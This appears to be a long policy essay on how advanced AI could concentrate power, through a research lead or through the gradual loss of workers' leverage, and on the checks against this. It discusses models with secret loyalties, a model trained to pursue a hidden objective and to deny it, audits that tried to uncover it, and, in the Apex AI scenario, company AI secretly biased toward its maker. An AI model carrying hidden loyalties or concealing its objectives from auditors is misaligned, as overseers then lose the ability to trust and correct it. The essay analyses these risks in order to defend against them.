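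A country that buys its AI from abroad would resemble an oil producer before nationalisation, because most of the profits would leave the country. But the early oil producers kept their other jobs, and a country that imported AI could lose jobs as well as profits. Oil powers other industries but doesn't do their mental work. Carvalho emphasises that AI is an input to a very wide range of mental work, and that a few companies in California and China could supply it everywhere.

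Oil states also differ from a fully automated state because their rulers depend on human soldiers. Andersen and colleagues describe how oil governments spend heavily to buy the loyalty of their armed forces. This dependence limits the ruler, because soldiers can ask for more or support somebody else. The history of oil is therefore a better guide to the stage before armies are automated, when AI supplies much of the revenue but people still control the weapons. We can't infer from it how a ruler with an automated army would behave.

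### Wages and jobs in 2026

American workers now receive an unusually small share of national income. Their pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This measure excludes the earnings of self-employed people. Estimates of about 60%, like the one Kulveit and colleagues use, usually make some allowance for those earnings, so the gap between the two figures doesn't imply a sudden fall.

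The labor share measures how income is divided, but workers' leverage depends on what would happen if they stopped working. At a labor share of 50%, a walkout by half of all workers would cut output by only a quarter in Restrepo's automated economy, but by much more today. The labor share can also fall in a boom because profits grow faster than wages.

Employment figures give an early sign of which workers AI might replace. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This figure compares two groups and doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Employers can create such a gap without dismissing anyone by not replacing beginners who leave or are promoted.

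The French figures look similar but milder. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak job market as another explanation.

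In the story of Veldland, firms also stop hiring beginners first, but cautious employers do the same in an ordinary slump, and the three countries' figures don't show whether automation or a slump is the cause. The figures also don't measure leverage, because beginners have little of it. A bank can manage for months without new graduates, but would be in trouble within days if the people who run its payment systems walked out. Collective leverage could therefore remain high while young people's prospects get worse. The danger would come later, if experienced staff retired and nobody had trained to replace them.

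Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures count the firms that use AI, not how much work it does in them. A bakery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated most of its claims. The share could therefore reach 100% while workers lost almost no leverage, or stay at 25% while the largest employers replaced most of their staff.

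Strikes show leverage more directly, since workers withdraw their labor and see what they can get. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, gives two examples. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Striking American dockworkers later demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They did not get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups could still halt valuable work, and they used that leverage to slow the technology that threatened it. Most office workers have no union, and their employers could more easily send the work elsewhere.

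### Who pays for the government

Governments still get much of their money from people's work. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom. He doesn't define these taxes, but figures this high probably include all personal income tax. People pay some of that tax on dividends, rents and pensions, so the figures may overstate the share that comes from wages. But workers also pay sales taxes from their wages, and sales taxes make up a large part of British revenue.

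If, as before, a general strike has a one-in-four chance of success and would halve the revenue that depends on work, the earlier formula puts the largest concession worth making to avoid it at 8.4% of revenue in the United States and 5.8% in the United Kingdom. Elections, courts and habits evidently matter too much for tax shares to rank countries by their citizens' influence. The British figure is about a third lower than the American one, for example, but nobody would conclude that British governments listen to their citizens a third less.

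The link between taxes and political influence is also disputed. Historians of early modern England and France argue that people demanded representation because kings tried to tax them. But Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in that region had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy. A tax system that relies on workers gives them something to withhold, but they still have to organise and agree on what they want. A fall in the share of revenue from work would be more informative than its present level, especially if a few AI companies replaced the lost revenue.

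### The 2026 elections

AI became a prominent issue in American elections in 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured AI safety did well.

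American public opinion favored caution on AI. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

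The 2026 results count against the idea that money had already made votes irrelevant. In one of Acemoglu's models, the rich spend just enough on political influence to cancel the effect of democracy, but the AI industry's spending did not achieve this. Transformer also judged, however, that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and some groups may have done well because they backed candidates who would have won anyway. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

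The election also cannot show whether votes will still influence politicians after automation. Most voters' work was still needed in 2026, so politicians should have responded to public concern whether votes count in their own right or only because voters work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Botswana's 2024 election had nothing to do with AI, but it is more informative because the government there already had a large income from mines.

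People may also worry about AI without basing their vote on it. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew report in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own jobs. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs may still vote mainly on prices or immigration. By the time voters prioritize AI, they may have less leverage to back up their demands.

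Voting may also fail to protect democracy when unemployment is high. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. Angry voters could choose a leader who promises to punish the AI companies and then takes control of their systems. Still, the 2026 elections are good evidence that American voters could influence AI policy while automation was at an early stage. They could use that influence to protect their position before it weakened.

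### Signs that leverage is falling

Useful indicators would show what happens when people refuse to cooperate, or how far rulers could manage without them. Each indicator below also has an innocent explanation.

| What to watch | Sign of falling leverage | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in essential industries | Services keep running on AI, and strikers win less than they used to | Weak unions or new limits on strikes |
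| Experienced workers | Employers cut skilled staff as well as beginners, and output doesn't fall | A recession in one industry |
| Government revenue | The share from wages and workers' spending falls, while a few AI companies pay much more | A temporary boom in company profits |
| Police, army and tax offices | AI takes over decisions and enforcement, and few people remain who could refuse an order | Fewer staff, but the same human control over decisions |
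| Schools and health care | Governments cut spending while their revenue grows | Fewer children or cheaper services |
| Laws on AI | Majorities repeatedly vote for limits that never take effect | Slow legislatures or court challenges |

Strikes would probably give the earliest warning that people are losing political leverage, because an employer who can run a port or hospital without staff has little reason to hide it. Changes in tax revenue would take longer to appear, and a boom in AI profits could at first look like good news for public services. The most serious sign would be automation of the army and police, because a government that still needs soldiers has a reason to listen to their families even if it no longer needs anyone's taxes.

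## How the two routes differ and how each can strengthen the other

The research route and the diffusion route can both lead to concentrated power. For example, an army that no longer needs soldiers would be equally useful to a government that neglects its citizens and to someone plotting against that government. But the two routes unfold differently and give other people different chances to stop them.

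### The routes side by side

| | Research route | Diffusion route |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to gain the lead, perhaps years to turn it into control of a state | Years or decades |
| People in control at the end | One person to a few dozen | Probably thousands of owners, executives and officials, though the number could shrink |
| Intent | Someone has to decide to take power | Nobody has to want it |
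| Visibility | Preparations can stay secret, but a seizure by force is obvious | Job losses are obvious, but the loss of influence is not |
| Legality | Building the lead is mostly legal, and a coup is not | Nearly every step can be legal |
| Reversibility | Very hard to reverse after a successful coup | Reversible at first, then harder as labor leverage falls |
| Last good chance to intervene | Before the group's AI controls enough of the army and government | Before the state can do without human police, soldiers and officials |

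The two routes differ less in speed than they seem to. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a company would need a very large intelligence explosion to build a robot army quickly and in secret. A head of state who wanted the army's AI to obey him personally would not need one, since he could buy the AI from several competing companies after years of gradual adoption. Hadshar is not much reassured that armies usually buy new technology slowly, because an army that isn't used to vetting AI might suddenly buy a lot of it in a crisis. She would feel safer if the army had adopted AI at a medium pace all along.

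On the diffusion route, power can concentrate without anyone seeking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who resist replacing human workers eventually lose their positions to people who don't. On the AI research route, a company can also gain its lead for ordinary commercial reasons, but someone must then decide to use that lead against the state. Doing so is usually illegal, so police and courts have grounds to act if they find out in time. Diffusion can proceed through legal acts such as dismissing staff, lobbying against a tax and cutting a school budget, so opponents would have to change the law before police and courts could intervene.

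Citizens might get richer while they lose influence, and Kulveit and colleagues think this prosperity could hide the loss. Even powerful people might miss it. Hadshar doubts that they could easily tell ordinary corruption and collusion from a change that would permanently take away their power. They might also be preoccupied with the threat of war, or content because their investments had made them extremely rich.

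A coup is harder to undo. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems, but a single world power would have no rivals. Hadshar adds that several powers might divide the world's resources and have AI enforce the deal indefinitely, though she is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever.

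On the diffusion route, a legislature that still answers to voters has many years in which to change course. Changing course becomes harder as the government has less to fear from ignoring voters. Cancelling an election today would risk strikes, unrest and economic damage. Hadshar points out that a government with an automated economy and army might face none of these risks.

### Whether elites would lose power too

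Davidson doubts that the diffusion route would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote over a couple of days, he argues that it would concentrate power among a small part of humanity. Wages would disappear, but people would still own the companies and the chips and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to about the cost of running the copies, and governments could tax whatever was left.

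He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control of aligned AI. Only a few dozen people would have to cooperate, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them of trouble. He guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

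Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power doesn't always remain real power. The British king once had a large say in what the taxes were and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he now has almost no say over them. Kulveit expects government AI to serve institutions, not the people nominally in charge of them. A president could demand AI that served him personally, but this would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit thinks both the state and its citizens would fight it.

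Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals. Another reader objected that kings had not lost their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. The comparison is also weak because Parliament could raise soldiers and refuse taxes, whereas the opponents of a ruler with an automated army and a large income from AI could do neither.

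Competition is a better reason to think that elites could lose control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that he expects competitive pressure to force whichever party governs to disempower the population, and that he does not especially fear one party clinging to power. Leaders might foresee this disempowerment and still fail to cooperate, as they did before the First World War.

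In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the original paper's co-authors said a leader might knowingly accept a bargain that gives him a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Other leaders would then feel pressure to accept similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who tried to cooperate instead would have to divide the gains, and no way of dividing them is clearly correct.

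How much competition constrains leaders depends on how much growth they give up by treating citizens well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival countries start with equal economies. One spends nothing on its citizens and grows by 22% a year, while the other looks after them and grows by 20%. After twenty years the first economy is about 39% larger, a gap the second country could probably survive. If the growth rates are instead 30% and 20%, the first economy is nearly five times as large.

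Researchers disagree about which case is more realistic. Duvenaud described a conference he helped organise where one speaker discussed how competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant answered with a model in which two rival powers still spend a lot on welfare.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty frontier AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of senior people who would all have to cooperate. Their AI doesn't seek power, but it gives its owners a tiny benefit and diverts over 99% of the value to its own goals. Customers prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and people use new ideologies to excuse the losses. Davidson found this story, which requires partly misaligned AI, more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely.

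Davidson accepts that competition and cultural change could take power from nearly everyone without anybody seeking it. He disagrees with his critics only about what happens to the remaining elites, so the dispute matters little to most citizens. He has the better argument on that point, because his critics don't explain in any detail how the leaders of a superpower would lose an army that reliably obeyed them.

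The two sides also disagree about how secure ordinary owners would be. Kulveit argues that property rights and taxes both rely on the state, so people who live on dividends or benefits need it to treat them well. Davidson replies that everyone already relies on the state in this way. But a worker who loses his savings can still earn more. Automation would put most people in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension.

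Duvenaud added that ordinary people can miss out on new wealth even when nobody intends it. At the time of his interview, most of the big AI companies were private, so bigger investors could buy into them but the average person could not directly. If such a company later sells shares to the public, its early investors have already collected the gains up to that point.

### Acting now or later

Davidson would leave most work on the diffusion route for later. By the time a coup is apparent, it may be too late to stop, and powerful people will be pushing hard for it to succeed. Workers will probably lose their leverage more slowly. He thinks people will understand that problem much better once they can see it developing, and will have better AI to help them respond.

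Duvenaud is less confident than Davidson that citizens will still be able to respond. People have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly. AI may later help them coordinate much better, but their influence will also shrink, and he considers it an open question which change will come first. He also doubts that citizens would get the AI Davidson has in mind, because a government has good reason to keep fully capable systems for itself and allow the public only limited versions that won't help anyone organise against it.

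The earlier strike example shows how a response can come too late. The most the ruler would concede to avoid a strike was one-eighth of the revenue that depended on citizens' work. Suppose the state's revenue is 100 and a lasting protection, such as a constitutional right to an income, would cost him 6. Citizens can win it only while at least 48 of that revenue depends on their work. If that amount starts at 80 and falls by 4 a year, it drops below 48 after eight years. Even if the whole country agreed in the tenth year on what it needs, it could no longer win the protection.

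*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, likewise argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so. The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

If AI takes over office work long before robots can do manual jobs, manual workers could become more valuable for a while and gain leverage. Hadshar suggests that people could use this period to strengthen their institutions. But nobody knows whether this will happen, how long the leverage would last, or whether manual workers would use it to benefit anyone but themselves. Hadshar also sees a case for giving the slow economic changes less attention now, because they are hard to predict and hard to influence this early.

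Davidson's advice to wait makes sense for decisions that depend on facts nobody has yet, such as the right tax rate on AI profits. It makes less sense for rules about who controls the police and the army, because citizens can demand such rules more effectively while the government still needs its citizens.

### How lost leverage helps a coup

Plotters who seize the capital still need the country to function afterward, and today people can make that difficult by staying at home or blocking the roads. Duvenaud gives the example of Canadian truckers who protested a vaccine requirement for crossing the US border by driving to Canada's capital and honking for a few weeks. He says nobody will have a big truck to protest with in an automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it pressured the government. A government might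 install such a system to prevent crime, and anyone who later overthrew that government would then control the system.

Automation would also make it harder to tell who was in charge. Today, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, officials can phone soldiers they know to check. Duvenaud points out that if a few people had administrator access to a robot army, even the government might not know whom the robots obeyed until they used force.

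How widely AI is used also determines how much damage a secret loyalty can do. A model with a secret loyalty becomes dangerous once ministries, banks and air bases depend on it. They may all install it for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival, so the plotter doesn't have to persuade them.

Ordinary customers also help pay for a company's lead in AI research. When an insurer replaces its clerks with AI, the supplier can spend part of the insurer's payment on chips for its automated researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks a company with even a temporary monopoly on advanced AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. But selling AI also strengthens the customers, some of whom may be the leader's rivals or regulators.

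Duvenaud therefore expects people to gradually lose control of the state and much of the army to become automated before a coup or an unfamiliar kind of cartel government quickly takes over. Hadshar also expects many seizures of power to come at the end of a long and messy process. By then the plotters might belong to some new organisation of people and AI, and protections designed for today's government might not apply to it. If they are right, Davidson's comparison understates the danger of the diffusion route, because diffusion also makes a coup more likely to succeed, even if it concentrates power less than a coup does.

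### How a research lead affects jobs and rivals

A burst of AI research could make job losses much more sudden. If AI made three years of progress in four months, it might learn the work of several occupations at once, and people who lost one job would have fewer others to move into. Legislatures would still work at their usual pace, and 80,000 Hours warns that elections could come too rarely to have much influence. But job losses would speed up this way only if the company leading the research sold its new AI. If it kept its best models to itself, it would delay job losses elsewhere while its own advantage grew.

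A lead also weakens the government's bargaining position, because ministers will find it hard to refuse a company that is years ahead and supplies most of their revenue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company or country at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. 80,000 Hours gives the speculative example of resources in outer space, which the first to arrive might be able to defend indefinitely.

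Widespread use of AI can also restrain a leader, since newspapers, courts and rival companies could use it to uncover a plot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. Safety depends on who has authority in practice, and on whether others can hold them accountable and contest their decisions.

The number of people who use AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they can check its developers. If a million people consult the same company's model, they can all get the same false answer. They are safer using models from five independent companies, since a false answer from one may contradict the other four. But five good models would replace workers just as well as one, so this protection against a coup does not preserve workers' leverage.

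### The Apex AI scenario

An invented story from 80,000 Hours shows the routes combining. It follows Apex AI, a fictional American company, from 2029 to 2035.

| Year | What happens | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex's AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists, and progress accelerates. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months | Research |
| 2029 | The US government fears China and puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers | Research |
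| 2032 | AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment rises | Diffusion |
| 2032 | People with connections to the council or the major AI companies use the best AI, while most citizens get limited versions | Research |
| 2032 | The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal dies | Both |
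| 2035 | The American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Executives at Apex and Paradox steer every major decision through their AI | Both |

By 2035 the executives could seize the council in a coup, but they don't, because they don't need to. Their AI drafts most of the proposals and evaluates the options, and their security rules determine what the other members can read.

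The merger would give one company control of 60% of the computing power that trains and runs American AI. The two routes together prevent the president from stopping it. Apex's AI is secretly biased towards Apex, and less advanced models can't detect the bias. The warning of economic collapse is also easy to believe, because AI companies already supply most of the government's revenue. If workers still paid most of the tax, the president could oppose Apex with less risk to that revenue. If an independent organisation had equally good AI, it could show that the forecasts were wrong.

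The best opportunity to intervene comes in 2029, when the government decides who sits on the council and who builds its systems. Three years later the president can still propose blocking the merger, but has no independent way to check what would happen. Citizens can't help much either, because the AI advisers they consult mostly run on older Apex or Paradox models, which produce persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

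Parts of the story are hard to believe. The competitors start their own intelligence explosions only months after Apex, so some of them should soon have AI good enough to expose Apex. Foreign models could also contradict the council's forecasts, although a public determined to beat China might not trust a Chinese model. The economy would also have to grow by about 20% a year to triple between 2029 and 2035. 80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised and says events could take many other paths. Slower growth would give the president more time, but the council would still depend on Apex for its advice, as it has since 2029.

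## Checks inside AI companies and oversight from outside

In 80,000 Hours' story, by the time Apex's executives dominated the council, nobody else could check what their AI said. Obstacles to concentrating power work better earlier, while executives still depend on other people. The table lists the main obstacles, most of which Forethought recommends.

| Check | What it obstructs | Who could remove it | Main cost |
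|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model specification against illegitimate seizures of power | Getting AI to plan or carry out a coup | The executives who approve the specification | AI refuses some legitimate security and political work |
| AI trained to obey the law | Replacing officials and soldiers with AI that follows any order | The company, or whoever can change the law | Hesitation where the law is unclear |
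| Approval by several people | One person's exclusive access to the strongest models | Whoever appoints the approvers | Slower research |
| Security that also binds executives | Secret loyalties and unrestricted copies of a model | Executives, if the security staff answer to them | Slower research, and stored logs that courts can demand |
| Audits for hidden objectives | Secret loyalties | The company, unless a law or contract guarantees access | Exposure of trade secrets |
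| Whistleblower protection | Secrecy | A legislature | Some leaks of confidential information |
| Disclosure of internal deployment | A hidden lead | The company if disclosure is voluntary, otherwise a legislature | Rivals and spies learn what is possible |

### Rules the AI itself follows

A model specification is a document that states how a developer's AI should behave, and the developer trains the AI to follow it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a fair process, acts openly and remains accountable to courts, elections and the press. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* instead describe uses of its models that the company will not allow, including mass surveillance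 and eroding participation in civic life.

These rules may not cover internal models that build other models, which are what someone trying to seize power through automated AI research would use. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Forethought therefore wants research AI in particular to refuse to get around security or insert secret loyalties into other models.

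A model may also fail to recognise a plot because the steps can look like legitimate work. Lobbying is legal, and an engineer securing a network has to look for the same weaknesses as an attacker. Some plots would become visible only over many conversations, so Forethought recommends that companies log how people use their models and later review the logs in light of each user's job. This helps if a plotter needs many harmful answers, but in an army one could be enough, so Forethought would keep AI systems out of the military until they are far more reliable than they were in 2025.

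Forethought also suggests that AI should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. OpenAI's specification instead instructs models not to take it upon themselves to enforce the law, for example by whistleblowing. Both positions are reasonable, because an AI that reports its users could expose a coup, but it could also report innocent people, and a government could use the feature against its critics.

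### AI that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents should be designed to refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them when they can get away with it. A human assistant may refuse a criminal order partly for fear of prison. An AI has no such fear, so its developers would have to train it to refuse. The scholars want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and they consider this most urgent where governments use AI in place of officials.

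Law-following AI would prevent the crudest plots. For example, a law-following drone would refuse a chief executive's order to fire on legislators. Such AI would be less useful against a leader who can give legal orders or deceive it about the facts. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. An AI deceived by this story might help him because his orders would appear legal.

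Some dangerous acts are legal. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty, for example, may not break any law, so companies would have to forbid it separately. Relying on the law still has an advantage, because people have already argued over it and courts can interpret it, whereas a few employees can write a specification in private.

### Approval and security that bind executives

Rules built into a model give little protection if an executive can use a copy that lacks them. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious threat here, because they may have permissions that nobody else has, or be able to demand them. A company could make unrestricted models available only through a system that records every use, or require several people to approve access. It could also avoid training such models, except for occasional copies that it deletes after a test.

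Requiring several approvals makes a plot less likely to get through if the approvers decide independently. If each approver has a 20% chance of going along with the plot, three independent approvers will all agree to it less than 1% of the time. But if the chief executive picks three loyal friends, the chance may be close to 100%.

Forethought also proposes dividing the work of building a model. One team could write the specification, another could write the code that turns it into training data, and a third could run the training, so that nobody on a single team could easily insert a secret loyalty. Several people would review the code. Immediately after training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of the model and store it in several places. If the model's fingerprint later differed, that would show that someone had altered the model. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty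 already present when training ended.

Fine-tuning, the additional training that researchers routinely use in experiments, is the hardest problem because it can remove a model's restrictions. Blocking it would stop much of the research, and Forethought says nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent people from using it to remove restrictions. When under pressure, companies are more likely to keep a security measure if it barely slows their staff down, so research into less disruptive measures is also a safeguard.

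Companies can also leave a safeguard switched off. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with automated filters to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover conversations with contractors for the next eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. Nothing suggests that anyone intended it, but someone who wanted to exempt insiders might be able to hide the exemption for just as long.

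### Looking for hidden objectives

An audit for hidden objectives checks whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing something else. Marks and colleagues tested this kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade an AI's answers during training. The model learned of 52 such flaws, most of them invented, by training on artificial documents. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

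Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. All three found the hidden objective by searching the data, examining the model's internal workings and prompting it to behave in revealing ways. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find the objective. Forethought's report cites the experiment but gives the number of successful teams as four, when it was three.

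For this reason, Forethought wants auditors to have the weights and the training data, and ideally also the training code and its change history. But the experiment was small, and the auditors had an advantage because the training data contained documents about the flaws that the model exploited. A chief executive with obedient AI workers could delete such documents or give the auditors a false set. One failure also doesn't prove that questioning a model never works, especially since the fourth team might have succeeded with more time.

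Later work has used AI agents as auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the results of many attempts raised this to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Their agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The agent found behaviour learned from documents more easily than behaviour learned from examples, and training a model not to confess made the behaviour even harder to find. Some tools that worked well by themselves gave the agent little help.

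These results are evidence that audits would hinder a hurried or careless plotter. They are weaker evidence about a plotter whose AI is years ahead of the auditors', because in every experiment the people who hid the objective had roughly the same technology as the people who looked for it.

### What METR could and could not establish

Real reviewers have had much less access. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. METR staff reviewed that part of the report and say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of it. They could judge whether the company's argument supported its conclusion, but they could not test the models or check the evidence at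 its source.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

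So even limited access produced criticism that outsiders could not have made from the public version, and this was also true of the report's claim about research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

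The October review did not address the danger that Anthropic's leaders might want the AI to misbehave. Neither did METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which looked for agents that might escape their developers' control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment, but less than one of them to arguing that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The company also had Claude review its risk assessment. That may catch honest mistakes, but it would not protect against a Claude that was secretly loyal to someone.

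Reviews also arrive late. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October, fourteen weeks after that period ended. A company working at twice the ordinary pace makes more than six months of ordinary progress in that time. In a burst at nine times the ordinary pace, it would make almost two and a half years of progress, and the reviewers would be describing models that the company no longer used for anything important.

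Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced in October that a METR team would have roughly the same access as an employee, and that it was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

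In the November assessment of research speed, METR used a similar right to tell readers how much Anthropic had removed. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is legitimate, but it applies to the same evidence that would reveal a dangerous lead.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's main complaint is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The new terms, which Anthropic announced after Gyges wrote, address the veto but not this complaint. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners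 whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority and a bank can't remove them.

### Who could dismiss the chief executive

Evaluators can only report what they find, so someone else has to act on it. At most companies that is the board. In October 2026, a few weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic described an unusual arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under this arrangement, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares there are. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' share decides the election of the other directors.

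Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so on his figures the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. He also reports that they normally vote their special share by majority, so four people can decide most matters put to shareholders. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9% of the vote, while Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without a vote. If the founders can't agree, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

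In late October, the trust had four members and one empty seat. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The other members were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose most of the company's board, which can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He sits on the board, and his sister Daniela chairs it.

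This makes it hard for one person to control the company's formal institutions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees can't stop a training run themselves, and they could ask the directors to act only after learning of a plot.

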